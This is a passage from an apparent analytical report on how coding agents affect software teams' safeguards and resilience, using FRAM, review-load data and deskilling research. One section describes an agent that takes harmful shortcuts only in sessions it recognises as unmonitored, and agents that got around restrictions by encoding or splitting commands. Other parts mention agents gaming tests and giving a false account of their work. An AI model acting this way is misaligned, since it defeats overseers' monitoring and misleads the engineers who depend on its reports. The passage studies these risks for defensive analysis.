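Carlucci and colleagues move the policy function to the foreground for the first pattern because that pattern develops over months. Staff grant the agent an extra permission to get past an obstacle, and nobody withdraws it. Analysts delete a monitoring rule that has never caught anything real. Review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision makes sense locally, as in what safety researchers call practical drift.

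These adjustments all weaken the safeguards because they respond to the same pressures, such as productivity targets, tiresome false alarms and growing trust in the agent. Suppose the developer, the reviewer and the monitor each independently miss 10% of serious defects. All three miss the same defect in 0.1³ = 0.1% of cases. If each comes to miss 30%, the combined figure rises to 2.7%. An auditor who examined only one safeguard would greatly underestimate the change, because each misses three times as many defects while 27 times as many get past all three.

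Review can weaken as the number of changes grows, even if the rules stay the same. If a team has 40 hours of reviewers' time for 80 changes, each change gets 30 minutes. With 160 changes, each gets 15. The team still meets its requirement that a person review every change, but the review is likely to be less precise.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a software company, covering 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (code changes submitted for review) merged per engineer within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so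 each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

With these shares, reviewers in the invented team would have examined 71 of the 80 changes for 34 minutes each, and later 109 of the 160 for 22 minutes each. Leaving more changes to automated review gives reviewers somewhat more time for each of the others, although the changes are also larger.

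The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were not especially likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix in the next two weeks. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers at the company do not seem to have approved agents' work without thinking.

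The result is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality but weaker evidence against drift, because people reverse a change only after they notice a problem. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss undetected defects, incidents and poor maintainability. Human review at the company declined as the pattern predicts, but automated review may have caught much of what people no longer looked for. An analyst could distinguish a loss of safety margin from a successful reorganisation of review by planting known defects in a sample of changes and counting how many each safeguard catches.

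Review has become thinner at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. A general shortage of reviewers' attention would explain the fall in both groups better than misplaced trust in agents' code.

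### Model swap

When a company upgrades the model, the agent's performance can change suddenly while the monitor remains calibrated to the old model. Carlucci and colleagues suggest this could happen when staff get a new model before testing is finished or before anyone has adapted the controls. Reviewers who have learned to look for the old model's mistakes have the same problem.

Differences between models can be large enough for this to matter. A team that switched from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 5.5 to save money, but kept the same reviewers and alert thresholds, would immediately face nearly eight times as much test gaming if the rates in Ghosh's tests carried over to its work.

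The change is not always so abrupt. Three major models came out during the period He and colleagues studied, but developers adopted each one over several months. The company's logs did not record which model a developer used, and an invented release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The researchers therefore could not attribute any change to a particular model. To detect a swap, an analyst needs the model version in every session log and repeated runs on the same tasks before and after the change.

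### Codebase saturation

The third pattern comes from the loop in which the agent reads code it wrote earlier. Suppose the agent tends to treat a missing permission setting as permission granted. It writes the export feature that way, along with a test confirming that a user without a setting can export records. The reviewer accepts both. In later sessions, the agent finds this code and copies the approach. When a developer writes a stricter version months later, the old tests fail, and the developer concludes that the new code is wrong.

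Carlucci and colleagues argue that the agent's systematic biases can become part of the tests, documentation and expectations that people use to recognise a mistake. Errors that the agent makes every time are more dangerous here than random errors, because random errors differ from one session to the next and do not reinforce one another.

Nobody has measured how far this process has gone in a real codebase. The 90% figure from He and colleagues covers only new changes, and the makeup of a whole codebase changes more slowly. The company's codebase grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026, so much of it probably predates the agents.

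Some developers already rely on tests in a way that would make saturation harder to notice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at the authors' company. Several treated passing tests as a substitute for reading the code. One thought developers could ignore the source code entirely if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the specification captured what was wanted. That condition is essential because a test the agent wrote from its own code may only confirm the agent's misunderstanding.

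*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that, without an external specification, an AI reviewer can check whether code is consistent with itself but not whether it does what people intended. In the FRAM model, an analyst could add a function such as "to specify the required behaviour", performed by people outside the loop, and use its Output as a Control on integration. The test for the export feature would then come from the company's rule about who may see customer records.

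### Review anchored on the agent's rationale

The reviewer receives the agent's explanation together with the code. A reviewer who reads that a permission check was redundant is likely to look for confirmation that it was removed cleanly, and may not ask whether it was necessary. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time. If they are right, giving the invented team back its 30 minutes per change would not solve the problem.

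A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described reviewing the agent's reasoning and its summary of changes and concluding that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This check compares the code with the agent's intention, which may be mistaken.

A machine's comments can strongly direct a reviewer's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted defects. Those who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more low-severity issues than developers working unaided, but they did not find more high-severity ones or save time. The developers were reading another reviewer's comments, so the experiment supports the coupling between AI and human review more directly than it supports anchoring on the author's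 explanation.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers are wary of AI-authored changes. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported less initial trust in such changes, and they placed more importance on independent reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving one. Reviewers may act differently from how they report when they have a queue waiting. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, reviewers spent more time on code labelled as AI-generated but scrutinised it no differently. The code was actually human-written, and the label came with no explanation of the code that could have anchored the reviewers' judgement.

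A better test would give reviewers the same defective changes and show the agent's explanation before the code, after it, or not at all. If the explanation anchors reviewers, those who read it first should miss more of the defects it justifies.

Removing all information about how the agent worked could make review worse. Fan, Tian and Hiciano (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, gave AI reviewers the record of an agent's intermediate decisions, failed attempts and tests. Four ways of presenting and using this record raised the share of known issues the reviewers found by 4 to 7 percentage points, compared with seeing only the final change and the repository. A log of failed tests is evidence about the work, unlike a polished summary, which is the agent's interpretation of it. Reviewers could form a first opinion from the request and the code, then consult the log.

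### When the reviewer is a copy of the author

The AI reviewer and the monitor may run on the same model as the agent. AI review without a human is already common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined reviews of agent-written pull requests in repositories that also received human-written ones. Of the agent-written pull requests that were reviewed, 57.6% had recorded reviews only from agents, and 8.1% only from people. People may have inspected some changes without leaving a comment.

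If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same defect only 4% of the time. If they always miss the same defects, that figure is 20%. Copies of one model fall somewhere in between, because their shared training gives them some of the same misconceptions, but random sampling still makes their reviews differ.

Experiments on writing code give an idea of how much the copies have in common. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems several times each. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average, so two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs,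 and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

Nogueira and colleagues then had three programs vote on each answer. Voting achieved 27% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed when all three programs came from a single model, and 44% when they came from a mix of models.

This is partly because different models can misread the same specification. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. They ran 48 agent-written versions on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance, and the researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. In FRAM terms, this is upstream variability, which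 a second model will not remove. Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three.

Song tested review on 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. Two reviews in fresh sessions by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different developer's model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by the other model found, so the gain may have come from that model's ability as a reviewer rather than its independence. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original one.

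Choosing the strongest model for every function may also increase the overlap in their errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A capable reviewer from another company is a sensible choice, but an analyst should not multiply its miss rate by the agent's error rate as if the two were independent.

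The analyst can show this dependence in the FRAM model by adding another background function, "to supply the language model", whose Output is a Resource for the agent, the AI reviewer and the monitor. Replacing the language model then changes all three at once, and a weakness in it may affect both the work and two of the safeguards.

### An agent that works against the controls

All four patterns rest on FRAM's assumption that no function works against the controls. If that assumption is false, bad combinations can occur more often. Suppose the monitor does not cover 5% of sessions, and the agent takes a harmful shortcut in 2% of sessions. If shortcuts are unrelated to monitoring, 0.1% of sessions will have a shortcut and no monitor. If the agent could recognise unmonitored sessions and took its shortcuts only in those, the figure would rise to 2%, twenty times as many. The monitored sessions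 would then contain no harmful shortcuts, so a FRAM analyst who relied on them would see no variability to investigate.

The boundary is hard to draw in practice. An agent that tailors its code to a visible test is already defeating a control, even if it doesn't plan to deceive anyone. The public sources for the FRAM model also include OpenAI's reports of internal agents that got around restrictions by encoding commands, splitting them up or calling other copies of the same language model. FRAM can represent such behaviour as a workaround if the agent resorted to it because another route was blocked. The analyst should then treat the restriction as a condition the agent responds to rather than a fixed limit on what it does.

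To check the assumption, an analyst can compare runs in which the agent has reason to believe it is being monitored with runs in which it does not, keeping everything else the same. If the agent takes harmful shortcuts more often when it believes it is unobserved, the ordinary session logs are not a fair sample of its work, and the analyst needs a security analysis designed for an adversary.

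## Judging whether an agent adds adaptive capacity

The four patterns that Carlucci and colleagues describe all develop from conditions an analyst can list in advance, such as a vague request or a hurried approval. A team needs adaptive capacity to cope with events that nobody listed. An agent can make the team faster and more accurate on ordinary days but less able to cope with such events, so the analyst has to judge everyday performance and adaptive capacity separately.

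### Known variation and surprise

Suppose the server that supplies a project's software packages times out. This has happened before, so the coding agent waits and tries again. On another day the server works normally, but an attacker has hidden password-stealing code in one of the packages. The download succeeds and the tests pass, so the agent has nothing to react to. Once somebody notices, the team must work out which machines the package reached, decide what to disconnect, and find a way to keep the product running without that package.

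Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls an event like the hidden code a model surprise. Such an event exposes a gap in people's understanding of their own system, which a rare event doesn't necessarily do. For example, a disk may fail only once in five years, but a team with a spare disk and a written procedure is ready for it.

Every system can handle only a limited range of conditions. When events push a brittle system beyond that range, its performance collapses quickly. Graceful extensibility, Woods's term for the opposite of brittleness, is a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when a surprise challenges its limits. An emergency department that receives dozens of casualties at once needs this ability to find extra staff and beds, change who does what, and postpone less urgent treatment.

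An analyst can draw a FRAM instantiation for the timeout because the team knows how it unfolds. The hidden code may change the couplings, for example by forcing the team to get a Resource from a function that isn't in the model yet. Nobody can draw an instantiation of that change beforehand, but the analyst can ask what the team would use to rearrange its work, and whether the agent would help.

### Saturation and help from neighbours

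Woods derives his theory of graceful extensibility from the assumptions that resources are always finite and change never stops. His ten "proto-theorems" describe how units of adaptive behaviour avoid running out of responses, how they affect one another, and how their limited viewpoint leads them to misjudge their own capacity. A unit can be a person, a team or a whole organisation. Its capacity for manoeuvre is the part of its range of responses that it has not yet used. A unit is saturated when current demands have used up the whole range, so it cannot respond to anything more.

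Suppose five engineers on call can each handle two alerts an hour, and six alerts arrive in an ordinary hour. The engineers have room for four more. An agent that resolves three of the six raises this to seven. If the company then moves two engineers to other work, the remaining three can handle six alerts and receive three, which still looks comfortable. If a new kind of failure then cuts the agent off from its tools, its three alerts go back to the engineers, who have no capacity left to work on the failure itself. Without the agent, the original five would have had room for four more alerts.

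Woods warns that organisations under pressure to produce can easily remove the resources they would need in a surprise, because people elsewhere don't see what those resources are for. The agent in this example did its job well. The company lost its reserve because it treated help with familiar alerts as a replacement for people who could also handle unfamiliar ones.

No unit has enough range to handle every surprise alone, so units also depend on their neighbours. When one approaches saturation, others can take over some of its work or protect themselves in ways that make its situation worse. For example, a hospital ward that delays admissions to spare its nurses leaves patients waiting in an emergency department that may already be full.

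Woods describes three ways in which adaptive systems break down. The last column gives invented examples for a coding agent.

| Breakdown | What happens | Skill that reduces the risk | How an agent could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompensation | Problems spread faster than the system can respond, until it has no responses left | Anticipation | During an outage, it submits fixes faster than people can check them |
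| Working at cross-purposes | Units reach their own goals in ways that hinder others | Synchronisation across roles and levels | It restarts a service while an engineer is examining the fault |
| Getting stuck in outdated approaches | Units keep to a strategy despite evidence that conditions have changed | Learning before a failure | It repeats a repair from its notes although the cause is now different |

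### Can an agent be such a unit?

Woods regards adaptation outside the plan as fundamentally human, but his theory does not exclude machines. He helped develop a flight-control algorithm that he cites as a way to enhance graceful extensibility. *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), a blog post on the theory, quotes his demanding requirement that a unit at any scale be able to adjust how it adapts. A thermostat does not qualify because it does not change how it controls the heating.

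A coding agent can adapt more than a thermostat can, because it can change its approach within the limits set by its permissions, its budget and the amount of text the model can take in. It is less clear whether an agent can tell when it is nearing those limits and respond. In ImpasseBench, many agents used up their steps on a barrier they could not remove, although a tool for handing over the problem helped most of them.

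Helping a neighbour requires information that agents often lack. A coding agent cannot slow down for an overloaded reviewer if it has no information about the reviewer's queue. A team could supply the queue's length as a Control on the agent's function, with an instruction to send fewer or smaller changes when the queue is long.

An agent may add adaptive capacity in one team but not in another that uses the same model, so it makes most sense to assess the model together with its surrounding software, its permissions and the people who can extend those permissions.

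### Hollnagel's four potentials as a checklist

Hollnagel divides resilient performance into four potentials. They describe an organisation as a whole, so an agent that lacks one can still be useful if somebody else provides it.

| Potential | What it involves | Question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Acting on disturbances and opportunities, with a prepared response or a new one | What does it do when the prepared responses fail? |
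| Monitor | Keeping track of what could soon affect performance, including one's own | Which signs of trouble reach it, and does it notice its own mistakes? |
| Learn | Drawing the right lessons from experience | Does it use what happened earlier in the task, and in previous tasks? |
| Anticipate | Preparing for developments further ahead | Does it leave itself and others room to act later? |

Much of the evidence on responding comes from obstacles that experimenters prepared. Live incident response, which means finding out why a running service is failing and restoring it, is more demanding. *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains that when a failure is completely new, the people on call have to work out what to do on the spot and then change the system while it is running. According to Woods, this takes the ability to recognise anomalies, coordinate across roles, stop a failure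 from spreading, decide which functions to preserve and prepare for recovery, all quickly.

An agent can search logs far faster than a person, which should help with recognising anomalies. A test in which the agent diagnoses a past outage from its records measures little beyond anomaly recognition, because the outage does not get worse while the agent works and nobody else is trying to repair the same service. An analyst needs evidence from incidents in which the agent's actions affect what the responders have to deal with next.

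Deciding which functions to preserve also requires understanding what people want. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is an overall impression rather than a measurement. The weakness would matter most in an outage, when nobody has time to write a careful request.

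Agents can monitor a great deal, but only through the channels somebody has connected. A team can sometimes fill a gap by supplying the missing information. For example, the negotiating agents that Sehgal and colleagues tested reached far more deals once each message included the time left. But a team cannot do this for a danger nobody has foreseen. Agents also monitor their own work unreliably. In the Odoo experiments, they almost always reported success.

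### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The best evidence on learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports scores for two versions of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

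In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The scores for the three later models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
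| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

On 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. It expressed the workings of each game as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. An agent that can do this can go beyond its initial model of the world, which partly answers the worry about literal-minded machines.

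The software around a model can greatly affect an agent's score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of retaining GPT-5.6's reasoning and condensing its history. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Constantin (2026) also attributes Astra's near-perfect result to the software, but the headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because models in the same standard setup differ by more than 30 percentage points.

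The amount of reasoning the model is allowed to do also matters more in the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 62.7% at maximum effort to 38.6% at medium effort. In the adapted setup, its score stayed above 98% at both levels. An engineer who changes how an agent stores its history, perhaps to save money, could therefore remove much of its ability to learn during an incident without changing the model. The agent's profile should record what information the agent carries from one step to the next, and any test should use the team's own settings.

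Teams can also improve this part of an agent themselves. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the ARC Prize paper competition by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the model builds symbolic models of the games but asks how robust this ability is, and expects many problems in open-ended work. The test's design partly supports this caution. A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that the rules are unfamiliar, and the only penalty for a wrong move is an extra move. In the case of the hidden password-stealing code, the agent had no reason to explore, and an engineer would not want it to experiment by deleting a database. The scores are strong evidence that agents can learn how an unfamiliar environment works, but much weaker evidence that they will notice when a familiar one has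 changed.

### People and agents sharing an orchard

ARC-AGI-3 has one player at a time, whereas *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4-based agents in a game about a shared resource. Six trees held up to 64 apples, and each player tried to collect as many as possible. Apples grew back at a rate that depended on how many were left on the tree, and a tree with none left disappeared permanently. Every game also included a program that harvested without restraint.

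The researchers disrupted the games by removing apples one, two or three times. Each time, if a tree had more than one apple, each of its apples had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of disappearing. This gave nine scenarios, which the groups played from mildest to harshest. Some groups could communicate; people used ten-second voice messages and agents used short texts. After each scenario, the agents answered 20 questions about it and saved the lessons for the next one.

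Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues measured the apples available, the surviving trees, the equality of the players' shares and the delay between one apple and the next. For each indicator k, the resilience score is

ρ_k = (t_d + F·Δt_f + R·Δt_r) / (t_d + Δt_f + Δt_r)

where t_d is the time before the disruption, Δt_f the time from then until the worst point, and Δt_r the time from the worst point to the end. F and R are the average levels of the indicator in the last two periods, as a share of an undisturbed baseline. (The paper defines them as integrals over time, but a score of 1 then matches the baseline only if they are averages.)

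Suppose a disruption comes at step 100 of 250 and the worst point at step 150. If the number of apples averages 70% of the baseline during the decline and 80% afterwards, the score is (100 + 0.7 × 50 + 0.8 × 100) / 250 = 0.86. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four indicators, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.6 and an ordinary average of 0.75.

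People were more resilient than agents across the disruption settings, and their scores hardly fell as the disruptions grew worse. Communication made only a modest difference to them. The agents' scores fell sharply when they could not communicate. With communication, their scores held up in several intermediate scenarios but were still low when losses were both frequent and severe. People and agents obtained apples at similar rates, but people seem to have been more resilient because they left the last apples on a tree, whereas agents tended to take them.

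Only people played a further series of 1,000-step games with slower regrowth, because the agents had been exhausting the orchard in fewer than 250 steps. About 60% of the trees survived, and groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in every scenario.

Of the four potentials, these agents did poorly at anticipating and at learning from one game to the next. They could store lessons but did not use them to cope better as the losses increased. However, the score does not measure recovery alone. All the groups were scored against the same baseline, so a group that strips the trees on an ordinary day gets a low score even if the disruption has no further effect. Because the order was fixed, the players also gained experience as the scenarios became harder, and after a few rounds a sudden loss of apples was known variation rather than a surprise.

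GPT-4 is several generations older than the models that have mastered ARC-AGI-3. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's limitations may extend to other agents that rely on planning, reflection and memory. The ARC-AGI-3 scores cast doubt on this when the task is learning a game's rules, but they don't show whether newer agents would leave the last apple for others. The study also never had people and agents play in the same group, so it cannot show whether an agent would make a human team more resilient.

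### Strong, wrong and badly coordinated

Woods expects agents to make such teams less resilient unless designers change direction. In his December 2025 talk, he combined the warning about literal-minded machines with the point that, as people delegate more authority to more capable machines, a machine that acts on a mistaken picture of the world does more damage. He called such machines "strong and wrong". He also argued that AI developers overestimate their algorithms' competence and underestimate the difficulty of anomalies and exceptions.

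Woods's other main argument concerns coordination. Different groups operate the many layers of a modern service, so a disruption in one place soon becomes a problem for people elsewhere. He cites the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, when a breakdown in one unit cut off critical services for many apparently unrelated organisations. An agent that correctly repairs its own part of such a system may still make things worse for the other groups.

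Progress on ARC-AGI-3 weakens the argument about literal-mindedness but not the one about coordination, because ARC-AGI-3 is a single-player game. The orchard study offers a little evidence on coordination. Agents used a larger share of their messages to announce their own plans than people did, while people asked more questions. Agreements were rare in both groups, so explicit bargaining does not explain why people got better results.

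Woods also summarises a study in which AI support helped or harmed people's performance depending on how difficult the problems were. Explanations from the AI did not improve the joint result. An analyst should therefore not assume an agent that speeds up work on easy incidents will also help with hard ones.

### Eighteen aviation incidents

The most detailed evidence in the talk comes from aviation. Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen incidents and accidents by following what the automated systems did. They traced how mismatches developed between the crew, the machines and the actual situation, and how the crew or the machines resolved them.

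Woods lists findings that automated systems sometimes counteracted or overruled crews trying to correct a deteriorating situation. One system could also hide another's misbehaviour by compensating for it, until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. A coding agent could similarly hide a failing database by repeatedly patching around it. The service would look healthy until the patches stopped working, and the engineers would then have to repair the database amid changes they had never seen.

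Safeguards also created problems. When they missed a fault, they delayed or misled the crew's diagnosis, and false alerts prompted inappropriate actions. Connections between systems spread failures that would otherwise have remained isolated. In some designs, the automation's complexity hid the fact that supposedly redundant parts could fail together. An agent and its AI reviewer can fail together in a similar way when they run on the same model.

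Crews also had trouble keeping track of the automation. They could not always tell who or what had authority over a function, and some configuration changes were hidden or poorly communicated. Control sometimes returned to them late and abruptly. Even so, the crews played the central part in resolving the automation's misbehaviour, by reconfiguring onboard systems.

The cases show how automation can reduce a crew's capacity for manoeuvre. Because they are all abnormal events, they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens or to compare flying with and without automation. Rayo and colleagues also recorded ways in which automation helped.

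Some of this does not apply to language models. Aircraft automation follows logic that engineers specified, and many of the failures began with faulty sensor data or flaws in that logic. A language-model agent chooses its actions as it works, so its errors take other forms, and an analyst cannot trace all its couplings from a design document. Engineers can ask an agent what it did, which a crew cannot do with an autopilot, but the answer may be false, as Luu's fabricated bug shows. A software team can also often restore an earlier version after a failure, while a crew has to handle the failure in flight.

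The findings about hidden changes, unclear authority and safeguards that share a weakness depend much less on how the machine works inside. An analyst can treat them as hypotheses about an agent and check each against the team's own incidents.

### Disrupting joint work and measuring recovery

A direct test, based on Woods's proposal to study joint activity, is to disrupt work in progress and observe how well people and machines coordinate and then resume the work despite the lingering effects. Some operators of digital services already learn from small failures during normal operations. A team trying out an agent should start with a copy of the service under realistic load, where a mistake cannot harm customers.

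The same people should work some sessions with the agent and others without it, in random order. Each session should use different disruptions of comparable difficulty, because a repeated event would not surprise them. Some disruptions should be familiar faults, and others should be events the team has not prepared for. A few should give the agent false information or cut it off from its tools, so that the analyst can see whether the team notices and takes over.

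A simple measure of the damage is

L = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

from the start of the disruption to full recovery, where Q(t) is the service delivered at time t as a share of the normal level. The result is the number of minutes of full service that the users lost. The test should also include undisturbed sessions in both conditions. The analyst can then compare each condition with its own undisturbed sessions, instead of using one shared baseline as in the orchard study, and so separate better recovery from better ordinary performance. The table gives invented results.

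| Disruption | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar fault | 50% of service for 40 minutes, a loss of 20 | 70% of service for 30 minutes, a loss of 9 |
| Unfamiliar event | 40% of service for 70 minutes, a loss of 42 | 20% of service for 90 minutes, a loss of 72 |

If 19 disruptions in 20 are familiar, the average loss is about 21 minutes without the agent and 12 with it. With the agent, the team handles known variation better but surprises much worse. The analyst should report the two separately, because a manager who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the agent had made the team more resilient.

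FRAM can help explain such a result. The analyst uses session logs and interviews with the responders to draw one instantiation of the work before the disruption and another of the work during it. The agent's help might appear as a new coupling, for example when its record of recent changes becomes an Input to diagnosis. If the engineers instead spend their time checking the agent's proposals, a new function such as "to check the agent's fixes" will appear, and it will need the same people as diagnosis.

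To test how close the team came to saturation, which lost service does not measure, experimenters can introduce a second, smaller disruption before the team has recovered from the first, and time the response. Suppose the team repairs the first fault equally fast with and without the agent, but takes twice as long to respond to the second when the agent is present. The agent has then used up capacity for manoeuvre that the team needed for further disruptions.

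## Checking what happens to people's capacity to adapt

A disruption test shows how well a team copes now. The same test may go differently a year later, even with the same agent, because people's skills have changed. An engineer who has spent that year approving an agent's repairs may no longer be able to make them alone. The analyst therefore has to check periodically what people can still do without the agent.

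### How the practice disappears

Suppose five engineers handle 120 faults a month in a running service, 100 of them routine and 20 hard. The team then starts sending every fault to an agent first. The agent resolves 88 routine faults and two hard ones, which leaves 30 for the engineers. Each engineer now handles six faults a month instead of 24, and the share of hard ones has risen from 17% to 60%.

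When the agent makes small daily adjustments, such as restarting a service or moving a job to a quieter hour, the engineers make fewer of them and their skill fades from lack of use. Their understanding of the system fades too, because they used to learn from routine faults how the service normally behaves and which warnings they could ignore. The agent then hands back the faults it can't resolve, and the engineers are less prepared than before for these hardest cases.

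*Ontological deskilling*, an article on medical expertise, describes the loss of opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation. The loss of correction is easy to overlook. An engineer who restarts the wrong service finds out within minutes, but if they only approve the agent's restart, they don't learn whether they would have chosen the right service themselves.

People can lose their capacity to adapt even if the agent makes no mistakes. The more reliably it handles routine faults, the less practice people get.

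### Bainbridge's ironies and the leftover principle

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in process plants and cockpits. She argued that a designer who considers operators unreliable tries to eliminate them, but still leaves them the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support. They have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

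Designers who work this way follow what engineers call the leftover principle. *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hirose, 2020) defines it as automating everything that designers find feasible and leaving people the tasks that are too complex. A software team that keeps only the faults its agent can't resolve is following this principle, even if nobody chose it. A system designed this way depends on knowledge that operators may never have written down. Hirose used a FRAM simulation to study one piece of practical knowledge that steelworkers had handed down, and the results suggested reasons why it works. A team could lose such knowledge without noticing, because no document would change.

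Watching the agent does not replace the lost practice. Bainbridge cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Having them click "approve" on a long series of sound proposals probably has the same weakness.

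Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Senior engineers in 2026 likewise learned their trade before agents arrived. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good. An analyst who tests only senior engineers will miss never-skilling.

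*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extended the idea to training, procedures and design. Specialists in these fields tend to treat human variability as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. An agent also depends on this variability, for example when a developer rewrites a vague request before giving it to the agent.

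### Four separate losses

"Deskilling" covers several changes that need different remedies.

| Loss | What becomes harder | Example in a software team |
|---|---|---|
| Manual skill | Carrying out a known action quickly and correctly | Restoring a database by hand takes an hour instead of ten minutes |
| Diagnostic knowledge | Working out what is wrong and what else it affects | An engineer sees that the service is slow but doesn't know what depends on it |
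| Spare attention and time | Taking on an extra problem | Checking the agent's changes fills the day |
| Authority or willingness to intervene | Stopping or overruling the agent | The engineer on call lacks the permission, or assumes the agent knows better |

In the plants Bainbridge described, a skilled operator could bring a process to a new level with few actions. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, and then can't tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own last action. Correcting those actions adds to the workload when the operator may already be dealing with a fault.

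To diagnose a problem, people need long-term knowledge of the process and short-term knowledge of its current state. They retrieve the long-term knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they acquire it mainly by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a picture of the current state. An engineer woken by an alert at night has had no such preparation.

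People can run short of attention and time even when they all remain highly skilled. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

Willingness to intervene depends partly on confidence. At one automated plant, operators would switch the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Bainbridge uses this example to show how much people value their skills, and adds that skilled operators know they can take over if necessary. Even if switching to manual breached procedure, a FRAM analyst should ask whether it gave the operators practice that their official duties no longer provided. The British Society of Echocardiography, the professional body for heart ultrasound, warns of the opposite tendency in its position statement, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*. It says staff who don't have to stay actively engaged may over-rely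 on AI and fail to question its errors.

### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

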